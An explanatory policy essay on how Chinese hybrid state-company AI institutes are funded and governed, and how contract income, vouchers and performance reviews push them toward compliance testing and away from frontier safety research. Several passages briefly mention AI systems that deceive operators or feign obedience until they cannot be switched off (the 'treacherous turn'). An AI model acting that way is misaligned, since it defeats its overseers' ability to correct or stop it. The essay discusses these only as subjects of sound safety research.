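# How hybrid state-company research institutes shape the agenda of AI safety research

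## What hybrid institutes are and what counts as AI safety work

A hybrid institute is a research body with its own legal identity that a government founds or backs and that companies or universities help fund, govern or use. China has many of them, which its officials call new-type research institutions (*xinxing yanfa jigou*), and Germany, France, Britain, Canada and Singapore have comparable bodies. Some do AI safety research, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. The field covers problems as different as a chatbot that leaks someone's private details and a future system that its developers can no longer switch off, and a laboratory with limited staff has to choose among them.

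Hybrid institutes face mixed pressures when choosing what to research. Governments expect them to serve industry, which needs help complying with existing rules. Yet several institute directors have warned publicly that advanced AI could escape human control. No known study isolates how the hybrid form affects what these institutes research, so most claims about its effect are inferred from their funding, governance and output.

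Hybrid institutes are easiest to understand by comparison with ministry laboratories, university departments and company laboratories. A ministry laboratory belongs to a government department. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that has run third-party tests of AI since 2018, is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of government-linked Chinese safety bodies by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A university department is part of its university, as the Institute for AI International Governance is part of Tsinghua University in Beijing. A company laboratory answers to the firm that funds it. The Diplomat's *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China*, an opinion article published in the months after GPT-4 appeared, argues that Baidu, Tencent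 and Alibaba set up their AI laboratories to raise profits and that many of the researchers worked as consultants to individual business units. It also argues that the corporate backers of DeepMind and OpenAI did not press them to earn revenue quickly, so company ownership does not by itself make research short-term.

A hybrid institute has several sponsors, meaning government bodies, companies or universities that found or fund it and can change or withdraw their support. Some companies are less closely involved and simply use what the institute provides. For example, the computing infrastructure of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen helped Huawei develop the PanGu language models, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin.

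### Where the Chinese form comes from

Shenzhen grew rich on labour-intensive manufacturing and had little research of its own. In 1995 its government agreed with Tsinghua University, about two thousand kilometres away, to found an applied research institute in the city. The institute, called the Research Institute of Tsinghua University in Shenzhen, began work in 1999. Conlé (2024) writes in *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes*, a policy brief on the province around Shenzhen, that most observers regard it as the first new-type research institution.

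Other universities from Beijing and Hong Kong followed. Between 2005 and 2009 the Guangdong provincial government signed agreements with the education ministry, the science ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These agreements brought national universities and academy institutes to more of the province's cities. After 2010 Shenzhen opened the model to technology firms and teams of entrepreneurs. Guangdong wrote formal rules in 2015, with support measures and evaluation criteria. By June 2023 it recognised 277 institutes, with at least one in each of its 21 prefecture-level cities.

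Conlé distinguishes three types among those 277: university satellites, which he considers the most important; platforms that commercialise a particular discovery, such as the genomics institute BGI Shenzhen; and research centres inside established firms, such as the appliance maker Midea. He writes that the centres inside firms work much like a subsidy programme for corporate research. Under provincial rules, all of them are expected to do research, turn results into products, incubate local companies and attract talent. A typical robotics institute advises factories on automation, adapts machines for them and fosters start-ups that do the same for profit.

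The idea entered national policy in the five-year plan for 2016–20. The fullest national text is the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*, dated 12 September 2019 ("new-style" and "new-type" translate the same Chinese term). It defines the institutions as independent legal bodies that "mainly engage in scientific research, technological innovation, and R&D services", with diversified investors, modern management, market-style operation and flexible employment. It also lists acceptable sources of income and, in principle, places the director under a board that includes the funders.

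An institute may register in one of three legal forms:

- A private science and technology non-enterprise unit, also translated as a social service institution, is a non-profit that a private person or social organisation runs. It may not pay dividends to its funders.
- A public institution is a non-profit that a government department creates and leads. Most Chinese universities and hospitals have this form. Their staff are not civil servants, and most, though not all, live at least partly on state money.
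- An enterprise registers as a company. It may make profits, which the ministry encourages it to put back into research, and it can apply for the tax breaks that high-tech firms enjoy.

New-type research institutions can take the form of public institutions, which, according to the translator's note in the English edition of the Opinions, government departments create and lead. That edition, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, therefore oversimplifies when it introduces the new institutions as "not state-run". Readers cannot tell from the term "new-type research institution" alone whether a city bureau, a university or a manufacturer is in charge.

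The Opinions also do not mention research on the safety of technology. They include provisions on research integrity and ethics, but are otherwise about moving inventions from laboratories into firms. China developed the hybrid institute model for technology transfer before its AI laboratories took up safety.

### Five institutes

Five Chinese AI institutes are most relevant to safety agendas. The table gives their origins and, as far as public descriptions make it clear, their legal form.

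| Institute | Opened | Founders | Legal form | New-type status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | November 2018 | Beijing's science commission and Haidian District, with universities and companies as founding members | Non-profit; registered category unconfirmed | Well supported |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2020 | Shanghai municipal government | Unconfirmed | Probable |
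| Zhejiang Lab | September 2017 | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba | Public institution with mixed ownership, as of 2017 | Probable |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | March 2018 | Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen | Unconfirmed | Doubtful today |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | By September 2024 | Beijing municipal government | Unconfirmed | Self-described |

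The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has the clearest documentation. The Beijing Municipal Government says the city's science and technology commission and Haidian District, home of Beijing's main university quarter, launched it. The science minister and the mayor both attended the opening on 14 November, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). An early report on the news site Huanqiu describes BAAI as the city's next new-type institution after its institutes for brain science and quantum information, and lists Peking and Tsinghua universities among its members alongside Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan. Huanqiu also reported that Huang told a conference nearly a year after the opening that BAAI was working under Beijing's 2018 trial measures for such institutions. BAAI calls itself a non-profit, which rules out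 an ordinary company but not the other two legal forms.

Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the last day of the city's World AI Conference, according to *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020). The laboratory's recruitment text describes it as "positioned as a national-level new-type research institute", and MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory classes it the same way. "Positioned as" is a statement of policy intent, but Shanghai also keeps a formal register of new-type institutions. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission counted 36 on file in its 2025 report, and it remains unconfirmed whether the laboratory is among them. The laboratory's mandate is mixed. Its recruitment drive sought both researchers in trustworthy AI and "innovation chain specialists" to handle technology commercialisation (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai AI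 Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent*, 2025).

Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou is the only one of the five institutes whose legal form one of its own officers has explained. China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017) describes a joint investment by the province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Two months after the opening, the deputy director, Yuan Jixin, told students at a recruitment fair that the laboratory was a public institution with mixed ownership, a combination he called a national first. A local newspaper's account of the fair, *底气十足的之江实验室首场校招不设人数上限* (Wang, Wu and Ke, 2017), also quotes him on the goal of becoming a national laboratory. Alibaba's role is less clear in later accounts. Yicai Global's *China's Zhejiang Appoints Alibaba Cloud's Founder as Director* names the province as sponsor and the university as co-organiser but gives Alibaba neither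 role, although the new director came from the company. *Practical Exploration of Promoting Achievement Transformation by New R&D Institutions* (Bao, Ling and Li, 2024) uses Zhejiang's provincial laboratories as its example of new-type institutions. Bao and Li work at the provincial Party school, so the paper is good evidence of how local officials use the term and weaker evidence of registration.

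Peng Cheng Laboratory is the doubtful case. Guangdong established it as a provincial laboratory, and Shenzhen funds and manages it, according to Shandong University's *A visit to Pengcheng Laboratory* (2019). MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* and the laboratory's description on China University Jobs, *Peng Cheng Laboratory*, use the new-type label. But the Shenzhen Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's list of postdoctoral host institutions, *2026年深圳市博士后设站单位名单*, lists it as "Pengcheng National Laboratory". National laboratories are an elite tier of state research. If the new name reflects a change in legal status, the central government has probably become a sponsor, and the laboratory is now closer to a state laboratory than to the Shenzhen model of the 1990s. In 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found unofficial claims that both Peng Cheng and Shanghai AI Laboratory had national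 status, but could confirm neither.

Beijing-AISI is the youngest of the five and the only one with safety in its name. A Beijing Normal University website describes it as a new type of research and development institution supervised by the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. In September 2024, Yi Zeng signed *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024) as the institute's director, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) lists him as its founding dean. The institute draws research teams from several universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and CAICT, and has partnerships with companies such as RealAI. Because CAICT is a ministry think tank, its involvement shows that think tanks and hybrid institutes are not fully separate. The institute's English abbreviation echoes that of the AI safety institutes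 Britain and the United States created in late 2023, which are government-backed bodies that study, test or coordinate work on AI risks. As of October 2024, however, the Chinese government had designated no such institute, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that some new bodies may have been positioning themselves for the title.

### Compliance work and frontier risk research

Compliance work means research, tests and tools whose main use is to help a developer or deployer meet a law, standard or certification. Frontier risk research means work on severe harms from the most capable AI systems, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The same piece of work can be both, because compliance work is defined by its use and frontier risk research by the harm it addresses. Plenty of work is neither, such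 as a study by researchers at Peng Cheng that measured the "cultural dimensions" of language models.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must review a generative AI product before a company can offer it to the Chinese public. In February 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued a technical document that sets out tests for bias, privacy violations and forbidden political content. Compliance work includes writing the test questions, running them and building filters for the answers that fail. Much of this work is content safety, which means preventing a model from producing prohibited output. In China, that includes political speech.

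BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, includes such items. Its "Safety and values" category checks whether a model's output is "harmful to the national image" or "maliciously slanders the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. The category also covers help with cyberattacks and other crimes, and leaks of private information. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* does not connect these items to the regulator's review. Counting the political ones as compliance work is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, based on their similarity to what the regulator wants.

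A 2021 paper with the English title *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* is an example of frontier risk research. It argues that people may be unable to state a goal precisely enough for a very capable system to follow safely. For example, a machine told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. The paper also discusses the "treacherous turn", the worry that a system will behave as its makers intend only until they can no longer disable it. Providers don't need such arguments to get a chatbot approved. BAAI's Huang Tiejun and Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, are among its authors, but Huang did not list BAAI as his affiliation. A count of BAAI's safety research would therefore include the paper if it went by person but not if it went by affiliation.

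Testing whether AI models help with chemical weapons can be both frontier safety research and compliance work. SALAD-Bench, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule for comparing AI models. It covers help with biological and chemical weapons, which is a frontier risk. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 also lists the danger that AI will lower the barriers to such weapons, so a developer who follows this voluntary framework could run those items to show that it has attended to the problem. If a later standard made the test compulsory, the same items would become compliance work while still concerning mass-casualty weapons. In autumn 2024 this was still hypothetical in China. The February document encouraged companies to consider longer-term dangers such as deception and self-improvement but gave no specific tests for them,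 and a later draft national standard left the passage out.

Because of this overlap, some compliance work also addresses severe risks. A rule can fund research on those risks, but it can also encourage superficial tests. The quickest way to satisfy a requirement about chemical weapons is to send the model a list of dangerous requests and count the refusals, the same method used to test for political content. A refusal count measures how often the model declines particular wordings. Finding out how much the model could help a determined chemist who got past the refusals takes slower and more expensive experiments. Two institutes could thus both report a "chemical weapons evaluation" when one has adapted its content filter tests and the other has studied the danger itself.

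"Main use" is also hard to observe. Once an institute puts a benchmark online, regulators, product teams and academics can all download it, and the institute may not know who relies on it. A more precise test would be whether the researchers would have done the work without the rule, but outsiders can seldom tell that from a finished paper. A classification of published work therefore has to be based on what the work measures and any standard it cites.

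### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" to mean protection from accidents and "security" to mean protection from enemies. *Anquan* appears in the Chinese terms for AI safety, cybersecurity and national security, so translators have to choose an English word each time.

Translators' choices between "safety" and "security" for *anquan* can mislead. The 2021 paper on loss of control has "security risks" in its English title, although researchers abroad would readily classify it as safety research. In October 2023 the China Cyberspace Security Association formed an expert committee on AI *anquan*, with representatives of BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory as vice-chairs. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives the committee's name once with "Security" and once with "Safety/Security". The committee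 later published the first Chinese text corpus officially promoted by the state, which readers would not expect from either English word.

The ambiguity extends to policy. Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment whom the survey cites, says the Communist Party's calls for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable have historically been more about national security and sovereign control over the technology than about technical safety. A safety researcher takes "controllable" to mean that a system obeys its operators, while an official may mean that no foreign government can cut off the supply chain.

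An institute that receives money for AI *anquan* can spend it on political content filters, defence against hackers or research into loss of control, and truthfully describe all of it as *anquan*. Peng Cheng's director, for example, writes about keeping humans in control of AI, while the laboratory also runs a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, which according to MERICS the Chinese military is believed to use for offensive exercises. A search for *anquan* in project titles would return both kinds of work. The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is also ambiguous. It can mean either general-purpose AI, which includes today's chatbots, or artificial general intelligence, which usually implies something much more powerful. A Chinese title about the *anquan* of *tongyong* AI could therefore refer to a study of a customer-service bot or of a superhuman system, and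 a reader would have to check the contents to find out which. In its English description, Beijing-AISI promises "solid security assurance for AI innovation and application" and, a few lines later, research on the "long-term risks and safety of artificial intelligence". These read as two tasks in English, but in Chinese *anquan* would serve for both "security" and "safety".

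## How funding rules steer the choice of research topics

An institute can describe almost any project as *anquan*, but it still needs someone to pay for the work. The 2019 Opinions from the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology let new-type research institutions choose their own topics, but also list where their funding should come from. Much of that funding comes from customers who want something specific.

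### Where the money comes from

The Opinions ask each institution to have "relatively stable sources of income" and name the main ones:

- investment by its funders
- fees for developing technology, transferring it, or providing technical services and advice
- government purchases of services
- grants for research projects

Money from funders can serve as base funding, which is not tied to particular projects and is therefore the easiest to spend on research that nobody has commissioned. Local governments may add operating funds, buildings, equipment and staff housing, but the Opinions set no minimum. In Guangdong, according to Conlé, even institutes registered as public institutions have no guaranteed state funding and operate outside the state staffing system. A director there may have to raise money several times to run a ten-year project.

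Fees and government purchases are contract income, which an institute earns by doing specified work for a customer. This income tends to favour compliance work because only a few companies build very capable models. A hospital or factory that has added a chatbot to its website has more use for someone who can check that the chatbot obeys the rules. A ministry worried about loss of control could still buy a study of it, and a company training a very capable model could pay for tests of whether the model deceives its operators.

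Local governments can increase this demand with innovation vouchers, which the Opinions recommend as a way to get firms to buy services from the institutes. In a typical voucher scheme, the government gives a firm a credit, the firm spends it at an institute, and the institute claims the money from the government. If a test costs 100,000 yuan and the voucher covers 40,000, the firm pays 60,000 and the institute receives the full price. The city's 40,000 yuan reaches the institute only because a firm wanted that test. If the city had paid the same sum as base funding, the institute could have spent it on a study with no customer.

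The Opinions do not specify whether vouchers can be spent on safety testing, so that would depend on local rules. There is already a market for help with the generative AI filing, and vouchers would make that help cheaper for firms wherever safety testing is eligible.

Conlé finds similar subsidies in Guangdong, where governments help local firms and other local bodies buy an institute's products and services. The institutes also get preferential access to government resources through joint "innovation platforms", such as laboratories, engineering centres and start-up incubators. Provincial or city governments finance most of the technical platforms, and the most common type, the engineering research centre, concentrates on applied work. Local funding suits research that strengthens a city's industry, because officials can point to the results, but it is a poor fit for research on severe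 AI risks, because most of the people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe live elsewhere.

The rules also affect individual researchers. The Opinions direct institutes to tie pay to performance, and they permit shares, stock options and dividends for staff who turn research into products. A researcher who invents a good content filter could own part of a company that sells it. A finding that a popular safety method fails on more capable models is also useful, but it would probably be harder to sell.

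### What performance reviews count

Local governments are supposed to review the institutes' performance and set their support according to the results. The ministry also plans its own follow-up evaluations, a national database and an annual report. Local science departments monitor the institutes and make "dynamic adjustments". An institute that does badly could therefore lose funding even if its founders are happy with it.

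Under the Opinions, reviews should cover scientific research, technological innovation and research services, emphasise the quality of innovation and the institute's contributions, and take account of users' evaluations. The text gives no weights, targets or list of indicators, so local officials are free to reward a paper on loss of control as highly as a successful product, though the text gives them no particular reason to.

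Guangdong expects four things from its institutes, which suggest what a local government might look for: technology for key industries, products, start-ups and talent. Frontier risk research could meet the first expectation if officials treated AI safety as a key technology, and the last if it attracted well-known scientists. Compliance work could meet all four, since a team that builds a testing tool can license it, form a company around it and hire engineers to maintain it.

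User evaluations probably also favour compliance work. A company that has bought a set of tests can tell reviewers whether they helped. The users of frontier risk research are mostly other researchers and a few AI developers. Its results may matter only years later, when models become capable enough for the problem to arise, so a reviewer who relies on this year's customers will miss most of its value.

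Periodic reviews can influence what scientists produce, as the State Key Laboratory of Robotics in Shenyang shows. *Controlling the Innovation Chain* (Groenewegen-Lau and Laha, 2023) explains that laboratories of this class receive steady annual funding as long as they pass a review every five years. The Shenyang laboratory was rated "good" in its first official evaluation, in 2012. To get a higher rating, its researchers would have to publish more often in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, which includes the most important journals but leaves out smaller ones, often in emerging fields. In 2017 the laboratory claimed 149 papers, 64 of them in indexed journals. Its director said that "a paper is not a scientific achievement", although he considered it an important representation of one.

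This is a state laboratory in a different field, and without a count from before the review, the figures can't show that its researchers changed course. The choice of index still matters for a young subject like AI safety, because much of its work appears at conferences or as preprints. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha also report that Beijing has been moving away from publication counts and toward rewarding commercialisation. That would help an institute with a product to sell, but for a researcher on loss of control, commercialisation would be an even worse measure of success than publication counts.

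### The Jiangsu Industrial Technology Research Institute

The Jiangsu Industrial Technology Research Institute (JITRI) shows what a new-type institution can become when it takes commercialisation seriously. It opened in 2013 in Jiangsu, the coastal province north of Shanghai, and has a headquarters, a set of specialised institutes and joint innovation centres with companies. *Dual Policy–Market Orchestration* (2025) traces its development from 2013 to 2023 through a thematic analysis of JITRI's website, its annual reports, news stories and academic articles. The analysis covers 920,000 Chinese characters of text, cut down from about 1.22 million.

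One account divides JITRI's history into three phases. From 2013 to 2015 the government dominated, and JITRI built its abilities through contract research and a system of project managers modelled on that of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Between 2016 and 2018 it added joint centres with companies and joined an international association of industrial research organisations. From 2019 it moved further toward open collaboration, including crowdsourced research. By the last phase, research teams could own 30 percent of the companies they spun off, and project managers had 80 percent autonomy over their budgets.

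By 2023 JITRI had reportedly incubated more than 1,200 technology ventures, commercialised more than 7,000 patents and served more than 20,000 enterprises. The study concludes that early government support, followed by a greater role for the market, turned the tension between the two into an advantage.

The study is reasonable evidence of what JITRI rewards and likes to report, but much weaker evidence that the funding model caused the results, and it can't show which research JITRI would have done under different rules. About 95 percent of the study's text, before it was trimmed, came from JITRI's own website and reports. The search terms required a mention of technology transfer or commercialisation, so they were likely to miss research that led to neither. The study also has no comparison institute, and its authors acknowledge that JITRI's unusual government ties make it hard to generalise.

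The study reports that 23 percent of JITRI's research projects had no path to commercialisation, and it treats this as a gap that the institute needed to close. Closing that gap is a sensible goal for an institute for industrial technology, but an AI laboratory with the same goal would have trouble justifying research on whether people could regain control of a system that resists being switched off.

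### The Fraunhofer rule

The Fraunhofer Society, Germany's main organisation for applied research, has more than 70 institutes. Since the 1970s, its public base funding has explicitly depended partly on how much its institutes earn from contracts. As a rule of thumb, a third of the research budget is base funding from the federal and state governments, a third comes from companies, and the rest comes from public projects that institutes win in competition.

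Fraunhofer's headquarters distributes part of the base funding according to how much each institute earns from industry, so a contract is worth more to an institute than the customer pays. If headquarters added 20 cents for every euro of industry income, for example, a €500,000 contract would bring the institute €600,000. A study with no customer would bring in nothing and use staff time that could have gone into another contract. The actual bonus rate varies and has been highest for institutes that earn a middling share of their budget from industry, which discourages institutes from becoming pure consultancies.

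The German system also protects a good deal of research from the market. Although a bonus within Fraunhofer's base funding rewards contracts, the rest pays for work that has no contract yet, including preparation for problems that industry and society may face in five or ten years. That horizon would suit much frontier risk research, though Fraunhofer's best-known work on AI safety concerns the assessment of AI products. A Guangdong institute with no guaranteed funding has less room to plan so far ahead, unless its founders are generous.

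The Opinions, the JITRI study and the Fraunhofer rule all concern applied research in general, and none deals directly with AI safety. Applying them to safety agendas requires a theory of how organisations respond when only some of their work is rewarded.

### When one task is easier to measure

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled how rewarding one part of a job can draw effort away from the others. A familiar example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores but who is also supposed to encourage curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure. A large bonus for scores will probably raise them, but some of the extra effort will come from the time and attention the teacher would have given to curiosity and clear thinking.

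In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks. The worker puts effort t₁ into the first and t₂ into the second, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer can't observe effort directly and sees only a noisy measure of each result. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α₁ for the first task and α₂ for the second. The worker adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more effort equals the bonus for it.

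If an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, unequal bonuses produce an extreme outcome: the worker spends all the time on the better-paid task. Now suppose that the employer has no usable measure of the second task, so α₂ has to be zero. Provided that the worker still does some of each task, the best bonus for the first one is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other. Finally, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in measuring the first task.

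The denominator reflects an older argument for modest bonuses, which is that people dislike having their pay depend on luck. The numerator adds a new argument based on how the tasks interact. When the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should lower the bonus on the measured task as the unmeasured one becomes more valuable. The best bonus can even be zero. A fixed wage then works better than rewarding the part of the job that is easy to count, as long as people will do some of the other part without extra pay. When the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should raise the bonus as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, because a stronger bonus for the measured task also produces more of the unmeasured one.

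In this model, an AI institute's sponsor is the employer and its managers are the worker. Compliance work is fairly easy to measure through customer payments, product test results and user questionnaires. Papers and citations measure the activity of frontier risk researchers, but nobody can readily count the accidents their work prevented, especially accidents involving systems that don't exist yet. The model therefore predicts that strong rewards for contract income and satisfied users will draw effort away from frontier risk research, even if every sponsor wants both kinds of work.

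Funding rules can also steer the choice of topics within frontier risk research. A sponsor who pays for each completed chemical weapons evaluation will probably get counts of how often models refuse requests instead of careful studies of the danger.

Unlike the worker in the model, an institute has several sponsors, who may reward different things, and its scientists may care a lot about severe risks whatever their pay. For example, a city that founded a laboratory for prestige might be very pleased with a famous paper on loss of control. The model gives a reason to expect institutes to favor measurable work, but only evidence about particular institutes can show how strongly they do.

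### A worked example

Suppose an institute has one unit of staff time and splits it between compliance work, c, and frontier research, f, so that c + f = 1. Its managers choose the split that maximises

3·2√c + 1·2√f

The square roots mean each extra hour on a task achieves a bit less than the one before. The 3 and the 1 mean compliance work earns three times the reward of the same amount of frontier research, counting fees, vouchers and reviews together. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes the rewards instead of deriving them from a contract.

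At the best split, a little more time is worth the same in either use, so 3/√c = 1/√f. Then c = 9f, which gives c = 0.9 and f = 0.1. A threefold difference in reward produces a ninefold difference in effort because, with these square roots, the ratio of efforts is the square of the ratio of rewards. Modest changes in reward could therefore matter a lot. If compliance work earned twice as much instead of three times as much, f would double to 0.2.

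Suppose a sponsor requires the institute to spend at least 5 percent of its time on frontier research. The institute already spends 10 percent, so it can report that it has met the requirement without moving anyone to a new project. If the sponsor requires 50 percent instead, frontier research (f) rises to 50 percent of the institute's time and compliance work (c) falls to 50 percent. The institute's total reward drops by about 11 percent, so its managers would have a motive to relabel some compliance work as frontier research. The ambiguity of *anquan* would make that easier.

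Extra money for frontier research has a similar weakness. A grant that pays for another 0.05 of staff time raises the total to 1.05, and the managers again prefer a split of nine to one in favor of compliance. Frontier research rises only from 0.1 to 0.105, because the grant pays for work the institute was going to do anyway and frees its other money for compliance. A grant for 0.5 of staff time raises frontier research to 0.5, because the institute has to spend all of it there, but the institute then moves the 0.1 it used to spend on frontier research to compliance.

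| Case | Compliance work | Dedicated frontier research | Effective frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earmark | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reserve 0.05 of existing time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reserve 0.5 of existing time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grant for an extra 0.05 | 0.945 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Grant for an extra 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A fifth of compliance work overlaps, same split | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
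| The same overlap, and it earns frontier credit | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Prominent people in China have proposed earmarks for safety. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reports that in November 2023 the investor and AI founder Lee Kai-Fu proposed that at least a fifth of researchers work on safety issues. Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, suggested 10 percent of capital. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan signed an international call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety. If the institute in the example applied these shares to frontier research, 10 percent would change nothing, a fifth would double the effort and a third would more than triple it. But the proposals concern safety in general, so an institute that does 0.9 units of compliance work could argue that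 it already exceeds all three.

The last two rows of the table account for overlap between the two kinds of work. Suppose a fifth of compliance work also serves frontier research, for instance because a required test also reveals something about a severe risk. If the institute keeps its original split, effective frontier research is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28, nearly three times the dedicated amount. Counting only the dedicated projects would therefore underestimate the institute's contribution.

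If the sponsor starts to give credit for the overlap, however, the managers have less reason to keep separate frontier projects. Their best choice is then to put all the staff on compliance work, which leaves effective frontier research at 0.2. That is twice the amount with no overlap but less than 0.28, and it includes no work on problems outside the compliance rules.

### Chinese public grants for AI safety

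Of the income sources in the Opinions, research grants are the most promising for frontier risk research, because they can pay for work that has no customer. New-type institutions may apply to the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, and to the National Key R&D Program, which supports more applied projects.

In 2023 Groenewegen-Lau and Laha put a typical NSFC grant at about 570,000 yuan and a typical Key R&D grant at about 20 million, some 35 times as much. The larger grants come with higher expectations of a commercial product. Many of the calls also include open competitions, in which officials and industry set a problem and researchers compete to solve it. A project on loss of control could win one of these if officials wrote a suitable problem. Otherwise the NSFC is the best fit, but a typical NSFC grant would cover little of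 the computing costs of experiments on large models.

At the start of 2024, there was little public money specifically for AI safety. Sixth Tone reported that Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise working on AI safety, had found no major state investment in safety research, either in grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China or in government plans and pilot schemes. A grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI had been announced the month before, too recently for anyone to judge its effect. Several local governments, including those of Beijing and Shanghai, had issued measures to promote advanced AI, and some of these called for research on aligning it with human intentions.

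Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was trying to make the internal workings of AI models easier to understand. He told Sixth Tone that safety research took up less than 30 percent of his time, partly because he couldn't get enough funding, especially from industry. He said many researchers relied on "self-motivation or voluntary investment of their time and effort", which is the unpaid goodwill that a fixed wage depends on in Holmström and Milgrom's model. Fu also worried that the work might not help his career, which suggests that goodwill alone would not support a large field for long.

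The NSFC has since grown. In 2025 it supported 58,800 projects with 37.07 billion yuan, or about $5.4 billion (Li, 2026, *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*). That is roughly 630,000 yuan per project. Its 2026 budget is 41.86 billion yuan, which CGTN (2026) describes as 6.09 percent above 2025 spending. In August it said it would fund more than 69,560 projects in 2026 (Jin, *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*).

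These totals show that funding for basic research is growing, but they cover every field of science and do not separate out AI safety. Safety researchers' share of the funding may be growing, shrinking or very small.

One programme of the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) comes closer to AI safety. The *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* invites proposals on "explainable and generalizable" AI methods. Explainability overlaps with Fu's kind of research, because people who understand how a model reaches its decisions are more likely to notice when something has gone wrong. But the programme is much broader, covering large generative models and brain-inspired AI and subsidising applications in physics, biology, health and materials science. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists directions for 2026 that include neural networks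 with built-in geometric symmetries, a data governance platform run by AI agents, and generative models for scientific computing. An institute could probably fund some safety-relevant research this way, but counting the whole programme as AI safety funding would be a serious exaggeration.

Chinese safety research has nevertheless expanded. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Salaries, general research grants and institutes' own budgets probably cover much of the work. If so, a list of grants with "safety" in the title would miss most of the money. The research would also depend on the priorities of university departments and institute directors, who can move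 staff to other work when a sponsor's interests change.

Donors could in principle fund research that sponsors don't reward, as they have for many safety groups in the United States and Britain, but this is harder in China. Foreign non-profits must register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account. In an October 2026 essay summarised by EconoTimes, the writer Nick Corvino describes independent Chinese safety researchers as having "basically no money", although the available figures do not show how much they receive. He argues that the funding system and the rules for non-profits favour work inside established institutions. Commercial safety providers depend on paying customers.

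## Who decides what the institutes study

Even if the director of a Chinese AI laboratory finds money for a team to study loss of control, several other people can still approve, reshape or stop the plan. The 2019 Opinions from China's Ministry of Science and Technology set out who they are and what each can do.

### The chain of decision

| Who | Role under the Opinions |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Takes responsibility for the institute, keeps it within its field, and can dissolve it |
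| Board | Selects the director, writes and amends the articles of association, and reviews development plans, annual work plans, budgets and pay |
| Director | Runs research and daily management, carries out the board's resolutions and answers to the board |
| Advisory committee | Gives advice on strategy, major scientific questions, research integrity and ethics |
| Party organisation | Provides "political guidance" and ensures that the institute follows the Party's leadership |

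The board should include funders, experts from industry and the research field, and representatives of the institute. The Opinions leave the number of seats for each group to the articles of association, the institute's founding rules, which also define the scope of its work. A city bureau might therefore have one vote in nine or a majority. The board system applies "in principle" to institutes with several investors, and local governments may write their own versions.

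The director in the example could point to Article 7, under which institutes should "independently determine R&D topics". Institutes may also create research units, move staff between them and assign equipment. These powers are probably enough for a small project. A director who moves three people from content filters to the study of deceptive models is doing the ordinary job of managing daily research.

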